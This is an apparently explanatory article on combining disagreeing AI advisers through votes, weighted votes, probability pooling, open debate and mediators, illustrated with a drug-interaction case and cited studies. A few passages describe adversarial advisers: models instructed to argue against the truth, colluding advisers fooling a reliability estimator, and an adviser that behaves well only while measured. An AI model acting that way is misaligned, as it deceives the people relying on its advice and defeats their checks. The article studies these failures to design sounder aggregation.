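# How to combine AI advisers that disagree, and how each method spreads or contains errors

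## What does it mean to combine AI advisers that disagree?

An AI adviser is an AI system that gives its own answer to a question someone else must decide. A person or an institution can put one question to several advisers, or to one adviser several times, and the answers often conflict. An aggregation protocol is the full procedure for turning those answers into one result, including who sees what, who speaks when, and what ends the exchange. Much of the research on such protocols concerns large language models that read and answer one another, which researchers call multi-agent debate. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies of it, including 14 from 2023 and 70 from 2025. They count roughly a dozen design decisions in any setup, and results are hard to compare when studies don't state those decisions.

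A medical question shows how much depends on the protocol. A doctor asks five advisers whether a patient can safely take two drugs together. A, B and C answer "safe", while D and E answer "unsafe". Only D has access to the patient's latest lab results, which show weak kidneys that would slow the removal of one of the drugs. E gives no reason beyond general caution. A wrong "safe" can injure the patient, while a wrong "unsafe" usually means using a second-best drug or extra monitoring.

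### One question, three protocols

In one-shot pooling, the advisers answer separately and a fixed rule combines their answers, so A never learns what D said. A majority rule returns "safe", three to two, but other rules can give different results from the same five replies. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) uses thresholds of 50%, 66% and 100% to decide when a group of advisers has agreed. Three out of five is 60%, so "safe" meets only the 50% threshold. A rule that reports "unsafe" whenever two advisers object would reverse the result. Under a bare vote, the laboratory finding does not reach the doctor. For this reason, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) recommends that a system keep a minority's warning of serious risk visible even when it presents one reconciled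 answer.

The protocol also includes the rules for breaking ties. Suppose A's answer is unreadable and the vote is tied at two to two. In Kaesberg's framework, which lets advisers talk before they vote, a tie sends them back for another round, and if they are still undecided at the round limit, the group returns the first adviser's answer. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) breaks ties alphabetically, which is reasonable for the option letters of a multiple-choice test but would resolve every tie in the drug case as "safe".

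Open discussion starts with the same separate answers. Each adviser then receives the question again, together with its own previous answer and the answers of the other four, and responds afresh. This repeats for a set number of rounds, and a majority vote over the last answers gives the result. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, write the procedure out formally, with a prompt that offers the other answers as additional advice and asks for an updated one. Nobody steers the exchange. (In some versions the advisers speak in turn, so that early answers reach later speakers within the same round.)

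The five advisers see different balances of opinion among their peers. Two of A's peers agree with it and two disagree, while only one of D's agrees and three disagree. The laboratory result may persuade A, B and C, so that all five vote "unsafe". Or E, which had little evidence for its answer, may switch in the first round. D then sees that all four of its peers say "safe" and switches in the second round, so that all five vote "safe". In both cases, a doctor who reads only the final tally sees a unanimous vote.

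In adaptive mediation, a program or model called the mediator monitors the disagreement and chooses who speaks, what the others see and when to stop. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, describe one such system in enough detail to apply it to the drug case. Each adviser reports a probability that the combination is safe, say 0.80 for A, 0.75 for B, 0.70 for C, 0.10 for D and 0.40 for E. The average is 0.55, close to complete uncertainty, and D's estimate is farthest from the average. The mediator calculates uncertainty and disagreement from these probabilities. It also measures repetition, new evidence, transcript length and premature agreement.

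The simplest version of the mediator then applies fixed thresholds. It challenges high confidence based on thin evidence, asks for clarification when advisers disagree strongly, and asks for a new fact when they repeat themselves. Otherwise it turns to the adviser that has spoken least. In the drug case it asks for clarification, and a separate routing rule gives the turn to D, the adviser farthest from the average. D explains the laboratory result in a transcript that all five read, all five report new probabilities, and the loop begins again. When the mediator ends the exchange, it doesn't answer the drug question itself, and the result is decided by a vote based on the advisers' own beliefs. If the new fact has pushed two of A, B and C below one half, and D and E have stayed there, the answer is "unsafe". If it has not, the transcript still contains D's reason.

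Mediators differ in how much they control. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) describes a trained moderator that stops the debate and also picks the final answer, which in effect adds a sixth opinion with authority over the other five. The control layer in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) has a much smaller role. A judge model scores how closely the positions align after each round, and a rule decides whether to stop. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026), a system in which AI jurors score other AI systems, lets its operator choose between separate scoring, one further round and several. It runs the further rounds only when the scores differ by more than a set amount. Where the protocol allows it, a mediator can also refer the case to a person.

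### Why the advisers disagree

A three-to-two split among advisers may be mostly chance, and the split alone doesn't reveal its cause. A language model draws its answer from a probability distribution, so the same model can answer "safe" on one run and "unsafe" on the next. Sasahara and colleagues calculate how often independent, equally accurate advisers will appear divided. If each of five advisers is right with probability 0.7, they split three to two, in either direction, in 10 × 0.7² × 0.3² = 44% of consultations, even if none of them knows anything the others don't. The formula is exact for repeated draws from one model with the same prompt and settings. More draws help against this kind of disagreement, as long as the model is right more often than wrong on the question.

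D's laboratory result is a different case, because the advisers know different things. Often advisers disagree because the documents they learned from or looked up conflict. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) sorts conflicts between published sources into changes over time, differences of scope or definition, differences in how a quantity was measured or estimated, and flat contradiction. Any of these could make the five advisers disagree. One may rely on a drug label that the manufacturer has since revised, or one may rely on a study of blood levels while another relies on a count of hospital admissions. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) classifies sources of uncertainty by the response each one calls for. When the source is a gap in knowledge, the response is to look the matter up or abstain.

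The advisers may also have interpreted the question differently. A may take "safe" to mean that no interaction occurs at ordinary doses, and E may take it to mean that the patient needs no extra monitoring, so both can be right. Goloburda and colleagues recommend asking the user in such cases, but someone must first notice the ambiguity. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) argues that ambiguity depends partly on the model, since two models given the same question may arrive at different subsets of its valid answers. An adviser can therefore be confident because it considered only one reading, and its confidence score may not show this.

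Some questions have no settled answer. Suppose all five advisers agree on the facts: the combination causes serious bleeding in one patient in 200 and relieves the pain of most others. Whether that is "safe" depends on what this patient is willing to risk. Sasahara and colleagues use drug interactions as their example of a question with a true answer, and the fairness of a policy as their example of one that is typically a matter of values. They add that deciding which kind of question one faces is itself a matter of governance, and that nobody should leave it to an AI system alone. The doctor's question involves both facts and values, as practical questions tend to. A milder problem arises when a question has several right answers. Asked which painkiller to use instead, three advisers may name three suitable drugs, and a vote among them would not show who is correct.

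The cause of a disagreement matters because the protocols handle some of the four causes better than others. Voting works well when advisers disagree by chance. It cannot supply a fact that most of them lack, and if some have misread the question, it combines answers to different questions. In a discussion, D can share its fact with the others, but A can also pass its error to D. The argument for a mediator is that it can choose an intervention to suit the cause, but this works only if it can tell the causes apart, and it has little to go on except what the advisers have written and the probabilities they report.

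### How to score a protocol

Suppose, from here on, that the combination is unsafe for this patient. The obvious measure is accuracy, the share of questions on which the final result is right. Li and colleagues break it down by comparing the majority answer before the exchange with the majority answer after it. They call it a collapse when a right majority turns wrong, and a correction when a wrong majority turns right. The change in accuracy equals corrections minus collapses, divided by the number of questions, so ten corrections and ten collapses would leave accuracy unchanged.

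Even this breakdown misses individual revisions in the drug case. The first majority is wrong, and if the discussion ends at five to nil for "safe", the majority is still wrong, so the case lands in the same cell as if no adviser had changed its answer. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) measures such changes with two rates. The harmful conformity rate is the share of right minority answers that switch to the wrong majority answer in the next round, and the beneficial correction rate is the share of wrong minority answers that switch to the right majority answer. The two have to be read together, since an adviser that always follows the majority scores 100% on both. Neither rate shows why an adviser switched. Conformity in the strict sense means that an adviser moves to its peers' answer because they hold it, without new evidence, and a count of switches cannot separate that from persuasion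 by a bad argument. At the group level, *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) cautions that a protocol should break up a wrong majority and preserve a right one, but that breaking up a wrong majority does not guarantee that the advisers reach the right answer.

Wrong unanimity is the share of questions on which all advisers give the same wrong answer. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way for panels of three. Wrong unanimity becomes harmful consensus when somebody is likely to act on the shared wrong or unsafe answer. Two protocols can have the same accuracy but very different rates of wrong unanimity. The figures below are invented, for 100 drug questions put to five advisers.

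| | Right, unanimous | Right, split | Wrong, split | Wrong, unanimous | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol 1 | 40 | 40 | 17 | 3 | 80% |
| Protocol 2 | 74 | 6 | 4 | 16 | 80% |

A doctor who double-checks every split answer can catch 17 of the 20 errors under Protocol 1, but only 4 of the 20 under Protocol 2. Protocol 1 requires checking 57 cases rather than 10, so Protocol 2 might be preferable where errors do little harm. But unanimous answers are less reliable under Protocol 2, where 16 of 90 are wrong, compared with 3 of 43 under Protocol 1.

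Harm-weighted loss counts each error in proportion to the damage it does, so a wrong "safe" counts more than a wrong "unsafe". Li and colleagues use a related idea, letting an evaluator give collapses and corrections different weights. For the drug question, the weights must also depend on the answer, because correcting a wrong "safe" protects a patient, while correcting a wrong "unsafe" mostly saves inconvenience.

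The methods also differ in how much computation, delay and human review time they require. With five advisers, one-shot pooling takes five model calls. Open discussion with three rounds of revision takes 20, and in 15 of them the adviser also has to read four other answers. A mediator may need fewer turns but more computation in each. The full version of *Consilience* tries out every available intervention before choosing one. With four interventions, that takes 24 calls a turn, if each message and each updated belief takes one call. Motger and colleagues found that studies seldom report performance together with token consumption or delay, so it is often unclear how much extra computation or time a gain in accuracy required.

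Accuracy alone cannot show how errors spread. In the drug case, the majority is wrong both before the discussion and after E and then D switch, so the score for this question stays the same, even though five advisers now support the same error and the only warning has disappeared. This is a small error cascade, in which later advisers adopt an error and their agreement makes it even more persuasive. Accuracy also doesn't show how advisers reach right answers. Batra and colleagues point out that an adviser that adopts a correct answer earns the same score as one that merely defers to a confident peer. Error correlation, the degree to which the advisers are wrong on the same questions, also matters. Questions with no reference answer cannot be scored, and for the 700 such questions in their set of 2,400, Batra and colleagues record only whether an adviser changes its position.

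To measure how errors spread, we also need to know how often advisers would change their answers without seeing each other's. Three rounds of discussion give them three more chances to think, and some would change their answers anyway. Batra and colleagues therefore run a reflection control, in which the same advisers work through the same questions for the same number of rounds and receive the same messages with the other advisers' answers removed. The peers' answers are the likely cause if, across many repeated runs, D abandons "unsafe" in the discussion but keeps it under reflection, and not if D abandons it as often in both.

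## How does one-shot pooling work, and when is it enough?

The simplest rule for one-shot pooling is a majority vote. The classic argument for it is the jury theorem, which Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem applies to a question with two possible answers, one of them right. It assumes that every adviser has the same probability p, above one half, of being right, and that the advisers err independently, so one adviser's error doesn't make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, the majority is right more often than a single adviser, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows.

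If three advisers are each independently right with probability 0.8, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With five such advisers, this rises to 94.2%.

| Accuracy of each adviser | 1 adviser | 3 advisers | 5 advisers | 11 advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.8% |
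| 0.6 | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 75.3% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 24.7% |

When each adviser is right less than half the time, a larger panel makes the majority vote less accurate. Eleven advisers who are each right 40% of the time return the wrong answer three times in four. This can happen even with advisers who score well on a test, because a test score is an average over easy and hard questions. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on seven questions out of eight, and 10% of the time on the eighth. Its average is 80%. A majority vote over five sampled answers per question raises that to only 86.9%, and no number of samples gets past 87.5%, because more samples make the wrong answer more likely to win on the eighth question.

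*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) tested such a vote. It used one multimodal model, prompted in three different ways, to classify speakers at city council meetings. The three versions were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. The vote gained only one percentage point over the best version because the three versions share many of their errors. By the theorem, independent classifiers with the same accuracies would have reached 94.3%, a gain of more than seven points. The study also tried rules that favour one kind of mistake. When two versions had to agree before a speaker was labelled a member of the public, 93% of those labels were correct. When one of two versions was enough, the rule found 85.4% of the public speakers, more than any other rule. Like the second rule, one that reports "unsafe" whenever two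 of five advisers object accepts more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangers.

### Why a good panel often looks divided

Under Condorcet's assumptions, larger panels are more accurate but also disagree more often. A panel of n advisers, each right with probability p, is unanimous only if all are right or all are wrong, so the chance of a split is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. Five advisers who are each right 80% of the time split on 67% of questions, although the majority is right on 94% of all questions.

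Sasahara and colleagues worked out whether the probability of a split or the probability of a right majority approaches 1 faster. When a large panel's majority is wrong, the margin is usually narrow, with about half the votes on each side. Each such sequence of votes has probability (p(1 − p))^(n/2), and there are nearly 2ⁿ of them, up to a slowly changing factor. The chance of a wrong majority therefore shrinks roughly like (2√(p(1 − p)))ⁿ, while the chance of unanimity shrinks like pⁿ. The two rates are equal when p = 2√(p(1 − p)). Squaring both sides gives p = 4(1 − p), so p = 4/5.

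At an accuracy of 0.7, each further adviser multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by about 0.92 and the chance of unanimity by 0.7, so as the panel grows, a split becomes near-certain sooner than a right majority does. At 0.9 the factors are 0.6 and 0.9, so a right majority becomes near-certain first. The order changes at an accuracy of 4/5, even under the stricter definition of a split that Sasahara and colleagues mostly use, which requires at least two votes on each side. Under that definition, with advisers at 0.7, fourteen is the smallest panel size at which a split (95.3%) is more likely than a right majority (93.8%).

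A split panel is therefore not a failed panel, whatever the person reading the tally makes of it. The margin is more informative than the mere fact of a split. If the majority leads by d votes, it is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d), and for five advisers at 0.8 this gives:

| Vote | How often it occurs | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 32.8% | 99.9% |
| 4–1 | 41.6% | 98.5% |
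| 3–2 | 25.6% | 80.0% |

A three-to-two majority is exactly as reliable as one adviser alone, because two of the votes on the larger side cancel the two on the smaller. For the doctor with the drug question, three votes for "safe" against two would leave a 20% chance of harm. These figures hold only if each adviser is right 80% of the time. Five advisers who were each right 20% of the time would produce the same splits equally often, but the majority would usually be wrong. The doctor cannot tell from the votes alone which kind of panel this is, and so needs separate evidence that the advisers are better than chance.

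### Weighting the votes

When advisers differ in accuracy, an equal vote can be less accurate than the best adviser alone. Suppose one adviser is right with probability 0.9, two others are each right with probability 0.6, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.324, only the best and one other with probability 0.432, and only the two weaker ones with probability 0.036, so the majority is right 79.2% of the time. A doctor who followed only the best adviser would be right 90% of the time.

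Bayes' rule gives the correct weights. Suppose "safe" and "unsafe" are equally likely beforehand. A vote for "safe" from an adviser with accuracy p multiplies the odds on "safe" by p/(1 − p), and a vote for "unsafe" divides them by the same number. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote gets the weight log(p/(1 − p)), and the answer with the larger total wins. Nitzan and Paroush published this rule in 1982.

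In natural logarithms, the adviser with 0.9 accuracy has a weight of 2.20, and each adviser with 0.6 accuracy has a weight of 0.41. The two weaker advisers have a combined weight of 0.81, so the weighted vote always returns the best adviser's answer and is right 90% of the time. Six advisers with 0.6 accuracy, all voting the other way, would be needed to overrule the best one. If the two weaker advisers had 0.8 accuracy instead, their combined weight would be 2.77, enough to overrule the best. The weighted vote would then give the same answer as a plain majority, which is right 92.8% of the time, more often than any single adviser. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that equal accuracies lead to equal weights, so a plain majority is the best rule for repeated draws from a single model.

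With more than two options, the odds need a correction. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) multiplies them by the number of wrong options, which assumes that errors are spread evenly across those options. An adviser that picks the right one of four options 40% of the time has corrected odds of 0.4 × 3/0.6 = 2, so it should get a positive weight even though it is wrong more often than right.

An adviser that is right less often than chance gets a negative weight, so its vote for one answer counts as evidence for the other. In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, Stan and Napoletano (2026) tested this with models they had instructed to argue against the truth. Those models had a measured reliability of between 0.18 and 0.24, low enough for the method to reverse their votes. But an adviser that behaves well while it is being measured and badly afterwards keeps its high weight until the next measurement.

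### Pooling probabilities

Advisers can also give probabilities, which preserve the difference between a firm "safe" and a hesitant one. Suppose three advisers put the probability that the combination is safe at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. The linear pool is the average, 0.733. The logarithmic pool averages the log-odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds. The odds here are 9, 2.33 and 1.5, and the cube root of their product, 31.5, is 3.16. Odds of 3.16 to 1 are a probability of 0.760.

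The two pools give similar results here, but they differ more when one adviser is close to certain. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) notes that the logarithmic pool is sensitive to probabilities near zero. If the first adviser answered 0.001 instead of 0.9, the linear pool would fall to 0.434 and the logarithmic pool to 0.132. The logarithmic pool's larger drop is useful if the adviser has seen a laboratory result, but dangerous if the adviser is merely overconfident.

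The correct formula depends on how the advisers arrived at their numbers. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) derive the conditions for pairs of reports in *Every pooling rule has its world*. Averaging is right when each adviser answered a different version of the question and only one version applies. Their example is a question about "Cambridge" that could mean the English or the American city. Multiplying the odds is right when the advisers start from the same base rate and have independent evidence. In the three-adviser example, this would give odds of 31.5 to 1, or a probability of 0.969. The logarithmic pool is right when the advisers all repeat the same evidence, since a repeated report should not strengthen the conclusion.

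These differences can change what the doctor does. A doctor who prescribes only above a probability of 0.95 would refuse at 0.733 and 0.760 but prescribe at 0.969. Tammet and colleagues prove that, for two reports, the three formulas always fall on the same side of one half, so a test that counts right and wrong answers at that threshold cannot show which formula is better. Multiplying the odds is the easiest formula to misuse. If 90% of all drug pairs are safe, two advisers who know nothing else about this pair will both answer 0.9, and the product of their odds is 81 to 1, a probability of 0.988. The correct answer is still 0.9, because neither adviser has added anything to the base rate. Dividing the product by the base-rate odds once corrects this.

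With language models, the choice of weights seems to matter at least as much as the choice of scale. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) combined forecasts of real events from 70 model configurations, made between July 2024 and June 2026. They formed 1,121 pairs, each weaker than the best forecaster in its comparison group, and checked how often a pair matched or beat that forecaster. A simple average did so for 6.2% of pairs and an average of log-odds for 4.6%. With weights fitted to past forecasts, linear pooling did so for 28.1% and log-odds pooling for 7.5%. The fitted weights did not have to add up to one, so they could also correct forecasts that ran too high or too low, but a control experiment indicated that this correction does not generally explain the gain. One weakness is that the study split subquestions randomly into training and test data, so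 related subquestions could end up in both and make the fitted weights look better than they are.

### A model that reads all the answers

A synthesising model reads the advisers' reasons, which votes and pools discard. In the prompt printed in *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses* (2025), the model is given the question and a list of "potential responses", and is told to review them and then give a correct answer with clear reasoning. In a more restricted version, the model may only pick the number of the best response. The "fuser" in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reads other models' verdicts together with their critiques. This is still one-shot pooling, because the advisers never see one another's work, but another model replaces the fixed formula.

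A synthesiser can choose the right answer even when most advisers are wrong. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) trains a model for these cases, in which a vote would amplify the error. In the drug question, a synthesiser that reads D's laboratory result could return "unsafe" against three votes. But it can also overrule a majority that is right, or prefer an answer because it is more persuasively written. The same paper reports that scoring models, which rank the candidate answers and select the best, sometimes introduce more errors than they remove.

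The more accurate the vote is, the less room a synthesiser has to improve on it. Suppose the majority is right 94.2% of the time and the synthesiser overturns 2% of the right majorities. It then has to correct about a third of the wrong ones to break even. In Stan and Napoletano's comparison, the synthesiser fell slightly short of breaking even. Three small models, gemma-3-27b-it, phi-4 and gpt-4.1-nano, judged whether claims were true. A plain vote was right in 73.4% of 4,500 trials, while a synthesiser built on gpt-4.1-mini, a stronger model than any of the three, was right in 71.8%. (The advisers did exchange messages before the vote, but this hardly affected the decisions in this part of the study.) One comparison with small models doesn't settle how well a current frontier model would do as a synthesiser.

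### Stated confidence or measured record?

The rules differ in what a designer has to know before the first real question arrives.

| Rule | What each adviser supplies | What the designer must know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | An answer | That the advisers are better than chance on this kind of question |
| Weighted vote | An answer | Each adviser's accuracy on similar questions |
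| Linear pool | A probability | How likely each adviser's reading of the case is to be the right one |
| Logarithmic pool | A probability other than 0 or 1 | How much evidence the advisers share and how far they exaggerate |
| Multiplied odds | A probability | The base rate, and that the evidence is independent |
| Synthesising model | An answer with reasons | How often the synthesiser overturns right and wrong majorities |

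Measuring each adviser's accuracy on similar questions takes a lot of work, because somebody has to supply the right answers. An easier substitute is to ask each adviser how confident it is and weight its vote by that confidence.

Weighting votes by stated confidence works tolerably well among repeated answers from one model. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) drew 16 answers per question from gpt-4.1-nano on eight classification tasks. Weighting the votes by a stated score from 0 to 10 beat plain voting, and so did weighting by three verbal levels, though by less. The paper presents this as an illustration and advises checking it in each new setting. Confidence computed from the model's internal probabilities, rather than stated by the model, can help more. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) kept only the most confident tenth of an 8-billion-parameter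 DeepSeek model's attempts at competition mathematics. This raised accuracy over a majority vote by an average of 5.3 percentage points, with gains of 0.3 to 9.4 points on individual competitions.

Even for a single model, the benefit of confidence weighting depends on how the model was trained. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared models trained with different methods. Two were almost equally accurate on a single attempt, at 62.7% and 62.9%, but confidence weighting added 1.5 points to the first model's majority-vote accuracy and only 0.4 points to the second's. It slightly lowered the accuracy of a third model's vote.

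Different models' probabilities are not on a common scale. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) asked several models for probabilities on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of academic subjects. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong, it had put more than 70% on its wrong answer in about a quarter of cases. For Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, the share was about four fifths. A rule that pools all three models' probabilities without adjustment gives the most weight to the models that are most confident when wrong.

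Zheng and Zhang then added four models of varying strength to these three and compared pooling by stated confidence with pooling by measured record. A majority vote was right on 84.2% of the MMLU-Pro questions. An equal average of the stated probabilities was right on 83.8%, so the extra information in the probabilities did not help. Weights based on each model's accuracy in the question's subject gave 85.3%. The best result, 87.8%, came from a method that Roger Cooke developed for human experts, which also accounts for how well each expert's probabilities matched the outcomes.

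Cooke's weight, as Zheng and Zhang apply it, is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities an adviser gave to the right answers on a set of test questions. Two advisers might each be right on nine questions out of ten. If the first puts 0.99 on the right answer nine times and 0.01 on it once, its geometric mean is 0.63. If the second puts 0.8 on the right answer nine times and 0.2 on it once, its geometric mean is 0.70. The second gets more weight because it was less confident in its one wrong answer.

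The advisers' track records have to come from questions like the ones they will be asked next. With five test questions per subject, the Cooke weights gave 85.9%, less than the 86.5% from a single weight per model across all subjects. With fifty, they gave 87.4%. Stan and Napoletano found that about 25 labelled cases were enough for most of their methods, but the gain over plain voting was only 1.7 points, as one would expect from three advisers with similar records. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) points out that weights look better than they are when they are tested on the questions used to fit them.

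*A Jury, Not an Electorate* estimates reliability from the pattern of agreement alone, which would remove the need for labelled answers. In Stan and Napoletano's comparison, the method that did this was right 65.9% of the time, compared with 73.4% for a plain vote. When two of the three advisers colluded on wrong answers, it rated those two as the reliable ones.

### When a single round of answers is enough

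A plain vote is hard to beat when the advisers are about equally good, have the same facts and disagree mostly by chance. On the easier test MMLU, Zheng and Zhang's three strongest models reached 94.2% by majority vote and 94.0% with Cooke's weights, so labelling questions to set the weights would not have helped. Large panels are also seldom necessary. In the forecasts that Peng and colleagues studied, adding a third member to a pair sometimes improved the results, but adding a fourth and a fifth brought no consistent improvement.

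When one adviser is clearly the best, it may be simpler to use that adviser alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 by itself scored 88.0% on MMLU-Pro, slightly above the best weighting of all seven models. But you first have to find out which adviser is best, and the answer may not hold in another setting. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark psychology assignments from three British universities. GPT-5.4 agreed best with the human markers at Cambridge but ranked the work least like them at Manchester Metropolitan. The models' own confidence ratings were uninformative. An average weighted by each model's record at the same university did not beat the best single model at any of the three. All the models marked weak work too high and strong work too low, and averaging cannot remove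 this error because they all make it in the same direction.

Pooling also cannot restore a fact that the answers leave out. In the drug case, suppose that every adviser except D is 70% accurate. D and E would then outweigh A, B and C only if D had been right on more than 84.5% of past questions. D has no such record, but it does have a laboratory result for this patient, which weights based on past questions do not reflect. A synthesising model could use the result only if D includes it in its answer.

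## How much do shared errors take away from a panel?

Most of the possible gain from a vote depends on the advisers making mistakes independently. Language models often err on the same cases, as the three versions of one model did when they classified speakers at council meetings.

Error correlation, written ρ (rho), measures this overlap. If each adviser scores 1 for a question it gets wrong and 0 for one it gets right, ρ is the ordinary correlation between two advisers' scores. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same questions. If each adviser is wrong with probability q, both are wrong on the same question with probability q² + ρq(1 − q). Two advisers who each err 20% of the time are both wrong on 4% of questions if ρ is 0, and on 12% if ρ is 0.5. When ρ is 0.5 and one of these advisers is wrong, the other is also wrong 60% of the time.

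Advisers can have correlated errors even if they never communicate. They may have learned from the same documents or lack the same fact, or the same questions may be hard for all of them. Discussion can add more correlation. The model in the earlier example is right 90% of the time on seven questions out of eight and 10% of the time on the eighth. Its repeated answers to any one question are independent, but ρ is 0.44 over the whole set because most of the failures are on the eighth question.

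### The effective number of advisers

On each question, some share of the panel is wrong. Across many questions that share varies, and for n independent advisers its variance is q(1 − q)/n. If every pair of advisers has correlation ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The effective number of advisers is the size of the independent panel that would have the same variance:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

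Survey statisticians use the same formula when they interview people in clusters, since neighbours tend to give similar answers.

| Error correlation | 3 advisers | 5 advisers | 10 advisers | 40 advisers | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 40 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 2.50 | 3.57 | 5.26 | 8.16 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 1.92 | 2.17 | 2.41 | 2.50 |
| 0.7 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.37 | 1.41 | 1.43 |

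As the panel grows, the effective number of advisers approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.7, going from five advisers to forty raises the effective number by less than 0.1.

The formula does not determine how often the majority is right. Consider two panels of three, in which every adviser is right 80% of the time and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, so both panels have an effective number of 1.5. In the first panel, all three are wrong on 12% of questions and exactly one is wrong on 24%, so the majority is right 88% of the time, eight points more often than a single adviser. In the second, all three are wrong on 4% of questions and exactly two are wrong on 24%, so the majority is right only 72% of the time, eight points less often than a single adviser. The results differ because pairwise correlations don't determine how errors are distributed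 across the whole panel.

### When the advisers sometimes share one draw

A simple model shows how a shared source of error limits a panel. With probability c, all the advisers give the same answer, as they would if they all copied the same drug label. Otherwise they answer independently. In both cases, each adviser is right with probability p. The correlation between any two advisers is then c, and the majority is right with probability cp + (1 − c)M, where M is the accuracy of an independent panel of the same size.

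| Advisers | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, c = 0.5 | Effective number, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| 3 | 89.6% | 84.8% | 1.50 |
| 5 | 94.2% | 87.1% | 1.67 |
| 11 | 98.8% | 89.4% | 1.83 |
| No limit | 100% | 90% | 2 |

At an accuracy of 0.8 and c = 0.5, no panel exceeds 90% accuracy, however large it is. On half of all questions, the advisers' answers come from the common draw, which is wrong one time in five, and extra advisers only repeat the error.

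The common draw does even more to weaken a unanimous vote as evidence. With independent errors, five advisers who all agree are right 99.9% of the time. With c = 0.5, they agree on 66% of questions instead of 33%, but only 85% of those unanimous answers are right. They are unanimously wrong on 1 question in 10, up from about 3 in 10,000. A four-to-one vote is still right 98.5% of the time, because the advisers can't have shared a draw if one of them dissents. Real models share errors less cleanly than this, so a doctor shouldn't conclude that a split vote is safer than a unanimous one. But the doctor needs to know how often the advisers fail together before treating their agreement as confirmation.

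### Ten copies of one model

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, trade in a prediction market, where traders buy shares in an answer and the price serves as the group's probability. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and each had one right and one wrong answer. The correlation among honest traders was 0.70, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

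That figure comes from markets that also contained traders told to bet against the truth. With only honest traders, the effective number of independent traders was between 1.41 and 1.48, whether the market had 5 traders or 40. These markets were right 66.0% to 69.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone. Each trader could see the current price, which may have added some correlation. When copies of Llama answered separately, the correlation was still 0.59, which makes ten copies equivalent to only 1.6 independent ones.

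Under the common-draw model, a very large panel with a correlation of 0.67 should be right about 80% of the time if each member is right 70% of the time. Forty traders fell far short of that. The comparison is rough because a market price isn't a majority vote, but the shortfall is probably due to misconceptions that make the AI model wrong more often than right on certain questions, where extra copies don't help. TruthfulQA has many such questions, and Begin and colleagues acknowledge that this may raise their correlations.

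Part of the overlap comes from preference optimisation, a stage of training in which developers teach a model to favour the kind of answer that raters preferred. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the open model Tulu 3 from before and after this stage. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the model with 8 billion parameters, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion model. Each copy of the larger model also became more accurate, with accuracy rising from 67.9% to 78.1%.

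### Different models, same wrong answers

If copies overlap this much, the natural remedy is to consult different models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much models actually differ. They used the recorded answers of 349 open models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models on 14,042 questions from another, HELM. They also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a CV with a job description. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

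When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, models matched on 42% of the questions they both got wrong, against 13% for random picks. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had disclosed any link between them.

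This percentage differs from ρ because it leaves out how often both models are wrong. But it matters a lot when advisers vote among several options. Suppose two of five advisers choose the right answer. That answer wins with two votes if the other three choose three different wrong options, but loses three to two if they all choose the same one.

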